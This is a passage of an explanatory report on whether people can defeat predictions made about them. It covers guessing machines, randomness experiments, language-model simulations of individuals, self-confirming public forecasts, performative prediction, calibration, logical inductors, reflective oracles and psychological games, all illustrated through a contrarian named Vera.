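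The premise is much more plausible when the neighbour uses a rough method that leaves out Vera's reasoning. Suppose the neighbour always predicts that Vera will drink whatever she drank the night before. If Vera knows this, she can switch drinks every night and the neighbour will always be wrong. She doesn't need perfect self-knowledge or an enormous amount of calculation. If the neighbour notices the pattern and starts predicting a switch, Vera has to notice that change too.

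### People against guessing machines

In the 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger, engineers at Bell Laboratories, built machines that predicted which of two options, such as left or right, a player would choose. The machine made each prediction before it registered the player's choice, so the player could not see the prediction in time to defy it.

Shannon's machine sorted recent play into eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost, whether she had then repeated her choice or switched, and whether she had won or lost again. For each situation, it stored what the player had done the last two times. If she had done the same thing both times, it guessed that she would do so again. Otherwise, it guessed at random. Over long runs, both engineers' machines guessed correctly somewhat more often than the half expected against a player who chose at random.

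The machines' advantage was small, but it shows that wanting to be unpredictable is not enough. People who try to behave randomly usually switch too often. If Vera switches drinks on 60% of evenings, a machine that always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time. If surprising the machine is worth 2 to her, she gets 0.8 an evening on average. She would average 1 if she tossed a coin and 2 if she knew the machine's guess.

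In principle, a player could have beaten Shannon's machine whenever it wasn't guessing at random. She would have needed to know its rule, remember her last two responses in each of the eight situations, and do the opposite of what it predicted. This nearly meets the third premise. But she would have had to keep that record in her head while playing, and the machine's random guesses would still have been right half the time.

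Playing against an opponent can help people behave less predictably. *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games* (Rapoport and Budescu, 1992) compared people playing a guessing game against each other with people trying to imitate a series of coin tosses. The players' choices were closer to random. A player who falls into a pattern may lose points for it, while someone imitating a coin gets no such feedback.

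Allen Neuringer had already shown in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (1986) that people can learn from more explicit feedback. Students typed long sequences of two digits and tried to make them random. At first, all their sequences differed clearly from random ones. Neuringer then gave them feedback from five statistical measures in one experiment and ten in another. With practice, they produced sequences that were indistinguishable on those measures from the output of a random number generator.

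This is good evidence that people can learn to be unpredictable, but a predictor who looked for a pattern that the ten measures missed might still do better than chance. The students also had many rounds of detailed feedback, which people rarely get about their everyday choices.

Even perfect randomness makes only the individual choices unpredictable. If Vera tosses a coin every evening, the neighbour can't do better than chance on any one evening but can safely forecast that she will drink coffee about half the time. Scriven replies that a contrarian can falsify forecasts of frequencies as well. If the neighbour predicts coffee on 70% of evenings, she can drink it on 30%. The same reversal would make a forecast of 50% come true, so Vera would have to choose some other frequency, which would make her easier to predict on each evening.

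A predictor may also be right about the kind of thing a person does but miss the details. Neuringer (2012) notes that researchers have found many regular relationships between people's or animals' surroundings and whole classes of response, even though responses within a class can vary. The neighbour may know that Vera will have a hot drink at eight but not whether it will be coffee or tea. Scriven also allows for this, since the proof concerns predictions of the exact option, not of a broad range.

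Adding options is another practical defence. In Scriven's Cold War example, an attacker chooses between two cities and the defender concentrates all its missiles around one. If the missiles stop 75% of attacks on the city they protect, the defender succeeds 37.5% of the time. If the attacker chooses among five cities, the figure falls to 15%. But the attacker may have to accept a less valuable target, just as Vera may occasionally have to drink cocoa, which she doesn't much like.

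### Stopping a movement that a computer has detected

Some predictors observe a person's body instead of her past choices. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016), in *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, recorded people's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp while they decided when to press a button with one foot. A computer looked for the readiness potential, a slow change in brain activity that tends to come before a voluntary movement. When it detected one, it turned on a red light, the signal not to move.

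People could usually cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it came on later, they often started to move even when they tried to stop. So an early sign of preparation in the brain didn't commit them to moving, and a computer that always predicted movement from that sign would sometimes have been wrong.

The experiment differs from the sealed envelope in two ways. The red light showed people that the computer had detected a coming movement, so they didn't have to work out its prediction. They were also following an instruction to stop, which is different from wanting to prove the computer wrong. The experiment mainly measured how much time a person needs between learning of a prediction and acting against it.

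### Simulations of individual people

Language models let predictors use a much wider range of information about a person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model answered survey questions as it predicted each person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were.

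On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio, not the share of answers the simulations got right. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and her simulation gets 68% right, the simulation scores 85%. The measure makes sense for stable attitudes, because a simulation can hardly be expected to predict a person better than she can repeat herself. It could be misleading for a contrarian, because if she answered at random both times, a simulation that guessed at random would get a perfect score.

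Later results were less impressive. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies in which people and their simulations answered new questions. The researchers had built each simulation from a large amount of earlier data about the person. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was about 0.2. A correlation of that size means that one set of answers explains only about 4% of the variation in the other.

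Peng and colleagues also compared these simulations with versions that had less personal information. The extra detail improved predictions of how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. A model may therefore correctly predict that Vera likes coffee more than most people do and still be poor at predicting what she will drink tonight.

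The people in both studies didn't see the predictions, but they also had no reason to try to defeat them. The results therefore measure how well a model predicts people who answer normally, not how well it would predict someone who wanted to surprise it. Naito and Shirado found that believing an AI system has made a hidden prediction can even lead people to act as though the prediction will be right.

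### How close a real person can come

For ordinary people, the third premise fails well before the limits of physics or computation matter. Vera has only a few minutes to decide, and she doesn't have the neighbour's notes or know exactly how the neighbour uses them. If she guesses wrongly about either, her attempt at defiance may be exactly what the neighbour expects. Scriven says that her best strategy depends partly on how likely she is to be mistaken about the predictor's information. Tossing a coin is safer because it works whatever else the neighbour knows, as long as the neighbour can't predict the toss.

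*The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* points out that someone who uses a secret prediction when dealing with the person it concerns risks revealing it. If the neighbour expects Vera to choose coffee and puts out milk for it, she can infer the prediction from the milk. A prediction is most secure if nobody acts on it until she has chosen, but then it isn't much use for influencing her or preparing for what she does.

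Vera could come closest to meeting the third premise if the neighbour used a publicly available program. Suppose the program always gives the same answer to the same data, the data consist only of her past drinks, and she has a copy of the program and the data. She can then run the program at 7:55 and learn the prediction while the envelope is still sealed. If it predicts coffee, she can drink tea at 8:00.

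Vera can keep defeating the prediction by consulting her copy of the program, as long as the program doesn't account for her doing so. If the neighbour learns that she consults it, the neighbour can run it too and write down the opposite of its answer. Vera can then reverse her own choice, but only if she realises what the neighbour has done. Each now has to work out how far the other has reasoned, and Vera can no longer use the program alone to tell what is in the envelope.

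## Forecasts that stay true after they are announced

Vera can always defy a card that names one drink by choosing a different one. If the card gives a percentage instead, such as "75% coffee", the system can adjust the number until it matches how she behaves after seeing it. Such a number is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Fixed points exist for large groups under mild conditions, but with one determined contrarian, the forecaster usually has to rely on some randomness in her choices, hide part of the forecast, or settle for being right on average.

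### The results of 1954

Suppose 60% of voters favour a candidate, but some switch to the underdog when they read that she is ahead. She loses a fifth of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 58%. If the pollster allows for this and publishes 58%, she gets 58.4%. When the published share is P, she gets 0.6 − 0.2(P − 0.5), which equals P at about 58.3%. The pollster can publish that figure and be right. If voters instead prefer to back a winner and move towards her at the same rate, the correct figure is 62.5%.

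Herbert Simon studied such cases in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity whose producers read a price forecast before deciding how much to supply. Both papers opposed a pessimistic view of public forecasts. According to Perdomo, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves.

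*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the results with the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the resulting outcome, and R is the reaction that connects them. A correct public forecast exists if p stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which in one dimension applies to continuous functions from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Let d(P) = R(P) − P, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Because R(P) is a share between 0 and 1, d can't be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1. Since d is continuous, it must equal zero for some forecast P, and that forecast is correct.

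The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it in practice. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people believe forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of public prediction are those of private prediction. That seems too optimistic when the forecaster can't learn R.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

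People who go against the crowd don't necessarily make the crowd's behavior harder to forecast. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. Hermits are closer to people with a need for uniqueness than to Vera, because they react to other people and not to the card.

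Everyone in the model revises their expectations after a mistake. In a group with many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. In a group of trackers, a forecast can come true just because everyone believes it, as when predicting a bank run starts one.

### One contrarian and a street full of them

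Suppose the system posts a card with a probability q that Vera will take coffee. Her bonus is now 2 times the posted probability of the drink she does not take, which matches the original table for c = 2 when q is 0 or 1. Coffee is worth 3 + 2(1 − q) to her and tea is worth 2 + 2q, so coffee beats tea by 3 − 4q. She takes coffee if q is below 75% and tea if it is above.

This breaks the continuity assumption. When the forecast is just below 75%, she takes coffee every time and the outcome exceeds the forecast by about 25 points, but once the forecast is just above 75%, she never takes it and the outcome falls short by about 75 points. The difference jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero.

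The only remaining candidate is exactly 75%, where both drinks are worth 3.5 to her. That forecast is true only if she takes coffee with 75% probability, and nothing makes her do so. She would be just as satisfied if she took coffee every evening, and the card would then be wrong.

A street of people like Vera is easier to forecast than Vera alone. A person who prefers coffee to tea by g and has a defiance bonus of c is indifferent at a threshold of q = 1/2 + g/(2c). Suppose 1,000 people have different values of g and c, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Each person's bonus therefore exceeds her preference for coffee, so she would falsify any card that named her own drink. The system instead posts one number, the share of the street that will drink coffee, and each person treats it as Vera treats her card.

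If the system posts a share q above 50%, the share of people with higher thresholds is 2(1 − q), which equals q when q is two thirds. The system can therefore post "67% of this street will drink coffee" and be correct to within a few people. Each person still switches abruptly, but at a different point, so the total changes gradually, which it could not do with only one person.

### Adding noise to Vera's choices

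Randomness in one person's choices has a similar effect. Under Boltzmann rationality, the model of random errors introduced earlier, Vera takes coffee with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(3 − 4q))). This is continuous in q, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a forecast that confirms itself, which satisfies

q = 1/(1 + exp(−β(3 − 4q))).

At β = 1, the solution is about 0.62. If the card reads "62% coffee", the person prefers coffee to tea by about 0.5 and, with this much noise in her choices, takes coffee about 62% of the time.

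The system could try to find this number by trial and error. Suppose it posts 50% every evening for a season, counts how often Vera takes coffee, and posts that frequency for the next season. It repeats this each season, and the seasons are long enough for chance variation to average out.

| β | Forecast that confirms itself | Result of reposting last season's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | Within a point of the answer after three seasons |
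| 1 | 62% | Settles, but takes nearly 40 seasons to come within a point |
| 2 | 66% | Ends up alternating between about 12% and 99% |
| 10 | 73% | Ends up alternating between almost 0% and almost 100% |

Whether repeated corrections converge on the fixed point depends on how strongly she reacts. Near that point, raising the card by one point lowers her coffee drinking by 4βq(1 − q) points. At β = 1, that is 0.94 points, so each correction overshoots the fixed point but ends slightly closer to it. At β = 2, it is 1.78 points, so each correction makes the error larger.

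A more careful search still works at β = 2. When the system posts 50%, Vera takes coffee on 88% of evenings, so 50% is too low. When it posts 75%, she takes coffee on 50%, so 75% is too high. The next two trials show that 62.5% is too low and 68.75% is too high, so the answer lies between them. Each further trial halves the remaining range. A true announced forecast can therefore exist even when the obvious search fails to find it.

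### Performative prediction

Perdomo and three colleagues formulated the modern version of this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced yields the same model. The card "62% coffee" is stable for Vera at β = 1, because the frequency measured after posting it is again 62%.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate it in terms of a number ρ. This number is the sensitivity of the data to changes in the model, multiplied by the smoothness of the loss function and divided by that function's curvature. The loss function measures how bad each error is. Retraining converges if ρ is less than 1.

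With squared error as the loss, smoothness and curvature cancel out, so ρ is the steepest slope of Vera's reaction, which equals β. The theorem therefore covers every β below 1, and β = 1 is the boundary. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining can fail at this boundary. It still succeeds for Vera when β = 1 because her reaction is that steep only at a card of 75%, and is gentler around 62%. It is slow, as the theory leads us to expect. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out that convergence slows as the sensitivity approaches 1.

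The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that retraining is not guaranteed to converge when any of them fails. It may still converge, and in this example it does until β reaches about 1.07.

Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could find a stable model when retraining fails. They proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that. The difficulty comes from models with many adjustable numbers. Vera's card has only one, so the halving search finds the answer quickly. A system that posts a long profile could face the harder problem if each line affects how she reacts to the others.

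The determined Vera, who makes no random errors, has no stable card. Farina and Perdomo recall an example of a pure contrarian from the 2020 paper, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Retraining on the whole history gives better results. Suppose the system first posts 50%, then each evening posts the share of all past evenings on which Vera took coffee, and that she takes coffee when she is indifferent. The first ten cards read 50%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 75%, 80%, 67%, 71%, 75% and 78%. She takes tea on the second evening and every fourth evening after that. The cards converge to 75%, and in the long run she takes coffee on 75% of evenings.

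Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result for "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single forecast chosen with hindsight. If a system picks at random from the forecasts such an algorithm has made, the mixture is approximately stable, however abruptly people react. For Vera, most of those forecasts are near 75%, and no single number would fit her record of drinks better. But each card still fails to match her behaviour on the evening she reads it.

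A stable forecast can also be less accurate than an unstable one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes stable models from "performatively optimal" ones, which have the smallest loss on the data they produce. If the system posts exactly 75% every evening and Vera breaks the tie in favour of coffee, she always takes coffee, and the average squared error is 0.25², or about 0.06. Under the stable mixture, she takes tea on a quarter of evenings, and the error is about 0.19. The fixed card has a third of the error, but retraining on the data it produces would change it to "100%".

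### Forecasting an opponent who sees the forecast

The noisy Vera reacts to each number in the same way every season, but a more hostile opponent could change her behaviour at any time to discredit the forecaster. Statisticians study this as a game in which the forecaster tries to be calibrated, meaning that 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number.

Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that a forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't be calibrated against every opponent, because an opponent can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is at most 50%. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), Foster and Hart point out that keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, since an opponent who knows the rule can calculate the next forecast. Vera could do this when she had a copy of the neighbour's program. With her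 threshold of 75%, any forecast she can see or calculate misses what she does by at least 25 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always become calibrated in the long run. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the game between the forecaster and an opponent. Each day, the forecaster chooses the probability of drawing each possible forecast. The opponent sees those probabilities and the complete history, then sets the probability of the event. The forecaster draws its forecast only after that.

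The result is therefore guaranteed only if Vera commits herself before she learns which number was drawn. She may know beforehand that the system will post 74% or 76% with equal probability. In this report's terms, the number on the card is a sealed prediction, even though the method behind it is public.

Calibration also takes time. Gupta and Ramdas show that the part of the error above a small tolerance fixed in advance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days, so halving it takes four times as many days. No method does better in the worst case.

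They also study a version in which the forecaster announces two nearby numbers, such as 74% and 76%, and the judge uses whichever is closer to the outcome. The opponent sees both numbers, but the forecaster no longer needs to randomise. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, faster than with randomised forecasts, so doubling the number of days halves it.

Foster and Hart still use single-number forecasts but make the calibration test less strict. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Ordinary calibration treats these as two separate forecasts, both badly wrong. "Smooth" calibration groups nearby forecasts together, which here gives 90 rainy days out of 300, or exactly 30%. Foster and Hart prove that a fixed rule can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent, including one who reads each forecast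 before acting.

This guarantee applies to announced forecasts, and it requires little, as the case of the determined Vera shows. Suppose the system posts 74.9% on three evenings and 75.1% on the fourth, then repeats the pattern. She takes coffee on the first three evenings and tea on the fourth, so the forecasts are all near 75% and she takes coffee 75% of the time. Yet every forecast is wrong in the ordinary sense, because she always takes coffee when the system posts 74.9% and never when it posts 75.1%.

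Smooth calibration can also find the kind of fixed point that the 1954 papers proved exists. Foster and Hart show that if a person always reacts to forecasts by the same continuous rule, a smoothly calibrated forecaster's forecasts must be close to a fixed point of that rule on most days. Unlike Simon's pollster, the forecaster doesn't need to know the rule beforehand.

### Logical inductors

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as a prediction market in which traders bet on sentences and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. A sentence's probability is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The market must set its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while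 risking a limited amount.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues define, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly when their algorithm's probability for it on day n is below p. If p = 0.75 and "true" means that Vera takes coffee, this is the rule by which she contradicts her card. They prove that the algorithm's probabilities for these sentences converge to p.

To see why, suppose the price were below 70 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence would be true on each of those days, so a trader could repeatedly buy a guaranteed dollar for less than 70 cents. If the price were above 80 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could repeatedly profit by selling. The ban on unlimited profits rules out both cases. The same argument works for any margin around 75 cents.

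*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that an inductor can recognise its own current probabilities to within a margin that shrinks over time, so ignorance of them does not protect it from the contrarian sentences. The paper compares these sentences to the puzzle of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a day he does not expect.

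Nothing here is hidden from Vera, but the result is approximate. Traders' bets have to change gradually with the price, so they can't exploit the exact point at which the sentence switches from true to false. On a day when the price is 74.99 cents, the sentence is true. The theorem also concerns only the long run and gives no date by which the price will be close to 75 cents.

### Reflective oracles

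In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid contradiction by randomising some answers. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability above some number. It must answer "yes" if the probability is higher than that number and "no" if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

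Suppose Vera asks the oracle whether she will take coffee with a probability above 75%, then takes tea if it answers "yes" and coffee if it answers "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because she would never take coffee, and always answering "no" would be wrong because she always would. But if the oracle answers "yes" a quarter of the time, she takes coffee with a probability of exactly 75%, and at that probability the oracle may give either answer.

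The determined Vera had no reason to split her choices 75 to 25, but here the oracle's random answers produce that split. This works only if nobody can know an answer before the oracle gives it. Once Vera has heard "yes", anyone who knows her rule can predict that she will choose tea.

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by repeatedly revising its answers, though it can't in general tell when an answer is final. The paper also raises doubts about whether we can justify assuming that everyone consults the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory, in which players reason about each other. Their oracle serves that purpose by showing that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but it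 isn't a design for a forecasting system.

### Predicting tonight's drink

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about a particular day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first alternates between 100% and 0% and is right each time. The second always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first predicts which days it will rain.

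The system that posts numbers near 75% resembles the second forecaster. A forecast of "75%" does little to help Vera's neighbour decide whether to put out milk for Vera's coffee tonight. The neighbour would learn more by checking whether the number on the card is slightly above or below 75%, since that settles what the determined Vera will drink.

Perdomo gives an example in which calibrated forecasts are as uninformative as they can be. In a version with Vera, she chooses with a weighted coin. If the probability on the card is 50% or lower, she sets the chance of coffee one percentage point above it, and if it is higher than 50%, she sets the chance one point below it, so every stated probability is slightly wrong.

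No single card is correct for her, but a system that randomly alternates between 50% and a number just above it will match her average and pass any test that doesn't distinguish sharply between nearby forecasts. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for guessing 50% every night. If the system posted "0%" instead, she would take coffee on only 1% of evenings. That forecast would be off by one percentage point, but it would be much more informative, with an average squared error of 0.01.

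People may also object to a probability as much as to a named drink. Someone who refuses to be categorised could find "62% coffee" just as presumptuous as "coffee". It may even seem more intrusive, because it implies that the system has measured her. Gorny and colleagues showed people ranges for how much they would give, not probabilities, so we can't tell from their experiment how people would react to "62%".

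Her point of indifference is 1/2 + g/(2c), so anyone who knows this formula and sees the card settle near 75% can work out that she cares twice as much about defying the card as about the difference between the drinks. The original card, "coffee", gave no information about her contrarian streak.

A probability is also harder for Vera to defy. She can prove "coffee" wrong in one evening by drinking tea, but no single drink can prove "75% coffee" wrong. To do that she would have to change her habits over many evenings, and a smoothly calibrated system would adjust its cards as she did, so it could keep a good record all year even if it annoyed her every night.

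## Whether a utility function can represent the wish not to be modelled

A well-calibrated card could match Vera's habits all year, but it would leave out that she hates having it on her wall. Her objection is also a preference, and a utility function can represent it if the outcomes being scored include whatever she objects to. That might be the card, the neighbour's private expectations, the existence of a model of her, or a statement about what she wants.

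### Acting against the forecast shown

Vera's wish to defy the card is the easiest to write down. Let a be the drink she takes, m the drink named on the card, and t(a) her taste for a. Then

u(a, m) = t(a) + c if a ≠ m, and u(a, m) = t(a) if a = m.

With t(coffee) = 3, t(tea) = 2 and c = 2, the formula gives the four values in her original table, so it describes her wish completely. As before, no card that names a drink can be true, and the false card "tea" pleases her most.

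But the system can't tell from her drinks alone which card she prefers. If we add 2 to both values under the card "coffee", coffee is worth 5 and tea is worth 6. She still takes tea under that card and coffee under the card "tea", but now she would rather see "coffee" on the wall. Because the system chooses the card, Vera never has to compare one card with the other. A description that predicts her drinks may therefore not be enough to please her. To learn which card she prefers, the system would have to ask her, or let her choose between two forecasting services that tend to post different cards.

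### Being hard to predict

An expectation, unlike a card that anyone can read, exists only in someone's mind. If Vera doesn't want the neighbour to be able to guess her drink, her satisfaction depends on what the neighbour believes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note in *Dynamic psychological games* (2009) that traditional game theory is poorly equipped to handle such motives. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to deal with them.

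In an ordinary game, utility depends only on what the players do, but in a psychological game it also depends on what they believe about each other's acts, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, set out the 1989 definition of equilibrium, which requires that the players' beliefs match what everyone does and that no player could gain by acting differently while those beliefs stay the same.

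Suppose Bob wants to surprise Alice with flowers, and she expects them with probability α. Bringing them today is worth 1 − α to him. Waiting for another day is worth α, because he would rather wait if she expects them. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) uses the same values for a marriage proposal. In the 1989 paper's flower example, by contrast, the man wanted to bring flowers only if the woman expected them.

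If Bob is certain to bring flowers and Alice's beliefs are accurate, α is 1 and he would do better to wait. If he is certain to wait, α is 0 and he would do better to bring them. In the only equilibrium, he tosses a fair coin, Alice expects flowers with probability 1/2, and both acts are worth 1/2.

This equilibrium exists because surprise comes in degrees. Bjorndahl and colleagues also consider a version of Bob who cares only about whether Alice is certain what he will do. If she has any doubt, bringing flowers is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so he should bring them rather than randomize. But if he is sure to bring them, an accurate Alice is certain of it, and he should wait. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even a randomized one. Bob's utility function has only four entries, so a preference can be easy to write down and still leave a person with no plan he would keep to once others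 knew it.

A more anxious Bob would also be put off proposing if Alice merely suspected a proposal, or suspected that he thought she suspected one, and so on without end. Bjorndahl and colleagues can write his utility function in three lines, but they find that neither proposing nor waiting is "rationalizable", which means that he can't justify either choice while assuming that everyone reasons well. Waiting makes sense only if there is some suspicion, and there would be none if everyone knew that he would sensibly wait.

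They also describe a person, Alice, who is contrarian only towards people who think badly of her. She and Bob are playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Alice normally defects, but she resents being expected to, so if Bob is certain that she will, defecting is worth −1 to her. She then cooperates, because cooperating is worth at least 0.

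People can also act against expectations without wanting to surprise anyone. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give an example in which one player can leave another with 5 points, or let her split 10 points by keeping either 9 or 1. If he expects her to keep 9, letting her split the points is generous, and she may repay him by keeping only 1. If he expects her to keep 1, letting her split them is greedy, and she keeps 9. If she cares enough about returning kindness, she has a reason to choose whichever split he doesn't expect, so an observer could easily mistake her for a contrarian.

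The same theory covers people who live up to expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a taxi passenger who feels guilty about disappointing the driver. If the guilt over each missing dollar bothers her more than losing a dollar would, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. In an example that Kwiatkowska and colleagues take from the 1989 paper, someone submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two people. One always rejects it, and the other prefers to accept if she thinks the proposer puts the chance of acceptance above one in six. She can always accept, never accept, or accept a third of the time, and the proposer's expectations will be right in each case. Several forecasts can therefore be correct for someone who lives up to expectations, but there may be only one or none for someone who wants to surprise.

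### When tossing a coin is better than choosing

Under ordinary expected utility, no one ever has a strict reason to randomise. If coffee is worth 3 and tea is worth 2, a fair coin toss between them is worth 2.5. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so randomising never helps, and it is harmless only when the drinks are equally good.

Suppose the percentage on Vera's card is now the neighbour's private expectation. If the neighbour expects Vera to choose coffee with probability p, coffee is again worth 3 + 2(1 − p) to Vera and tea is worth 2 + 2p. While p stays fixed, Vera still has no strict reason to randomise.

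She gains one if the neighbour's expectation depends on how she decides. Suppose she buys a machine that picks coffee with probability x, and the neighbour can see the setting. Then p = x, and her average utility is

x(5 − 2x) + (1 − x)(2 + 2x) = 2 + 5x − 4x².

If she sets the machine to make coffee with certainty, she gets 3. The best setting is a 62.5% chance of coffee, which gives her about 3.56. This is consistent with expected utility because the machine's setting changes the neighbour's belief, which is part of the outcome.

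Without the machine, she can't keep to 62.5%. If the neighbour expects coffee with that probability, coffee is worth 3.75 and tea is worth 3.25, so she would choose coffee every night. A neighbour who foresaw this would raise the estimate. The estimate is stable only at 75%, where both drinks are worth 3.5, so being free to change her mind leaves her about 0.06 worse off.

The loss can be much larger. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos, 1996) considers an executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner as much as possible but can't surprise the prisoner at all, because he can't commit himself to a random schedule. Geanakoplos treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Being able to take both boxes leaves a person worse off, because it changes what the predictor expects.

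*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) proves that every psychological game has an equivalent in which utility depends on the state of the world, and that state includes what people believe. This supports the view that a utility function can represent motives like these. Representing the wish to be hard to predict therefore requires a richer description of outcomes than representing the wish to defy a card, but not a new theory of choice.

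### People who choose to randomise

Some people like to randomise even when nobody is trying to predict them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose one lottery from each of several pairs. In one part, they told the students that each question would appear three times in a row, but 71% still gave different answers to the same question at least once. The students had no reason to collect a balanced set of lotteries, because the experimenters paid them for only one of these choices, picked at random.

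In another part, students could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin choose for them. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this, but 29% did so at least once. The students varied their answers almost entirely on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, the first lottery gave a three-in-four chance of 38 tokens and a one-in-four chance of 77, and the second gave an even chance of 16 or 94.

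In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva explain this with a model in which a person has several ways of valuing money and judges each option by the least favourable. As a simplified example, suppose one way of valuing scores two lotteries at 10 and 4, and another scores them at 4 and 10. Each lottery then counts as 4, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them scores 7 either way. Such a person doesn't maximise expected utility, and she strictly prefers to toss the coin.

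Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the evidence for hedging depends on assuming that people's tastes don't change between consecutive repetitions. They later found, in *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), that most people randomised in most questions, over very wide ranges of values. Adeney disputes the usual explanations for mixing in *Motivating Mixtures*. In an experiment designed to separate them, variability in people's choices accounted for most of the mixing, while a liking for mixtures or an inability to rank the options accounted for little.

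Random choices alone don't show that someone is hiding from a system, since she may be hedging. The system could compare her choices when someone is watching with her choices when nobody is. Someone who was hedging would keep randomising in private, but Vera would go back to coffee every night.

### Wanting nobody to have a true model

Vera may object to being modelled even if the model has no effect on her life. Suppose she loses k for each true fact about her preferences that an observer knows. If n is the number of such facts, her utility is

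u(a, n) = t(a) − kn.

Once the observer knows her tastes, she loses the same amount whichever drink she takes, so she takes coffee. A system that records only her drinks could predict them perfectly without detecting k. Her wish not to be modelled affects only the choices that change what others can learn about her. She might pay in cash, or refuse a loyalty card whose discounts are worth less to her than the privacy. If the observer doesn't yet know that she prefers coffee, and drinking it in company would reveal this, she takes tea in company whenever k exceeds 1.

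She cares about what the observer knows, which can include what the observer learns after her last choice. Ordinary game theory ignores what people learn after the last move. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim to show why that is a mistake when people care about their image. In the model, people choose how brightly to dress and want others to believe that their taste is average. They may all dress alike if nobody can ever observe their real tastes, but each wears what she likes if those tastes will be revealed afterwards anyway.

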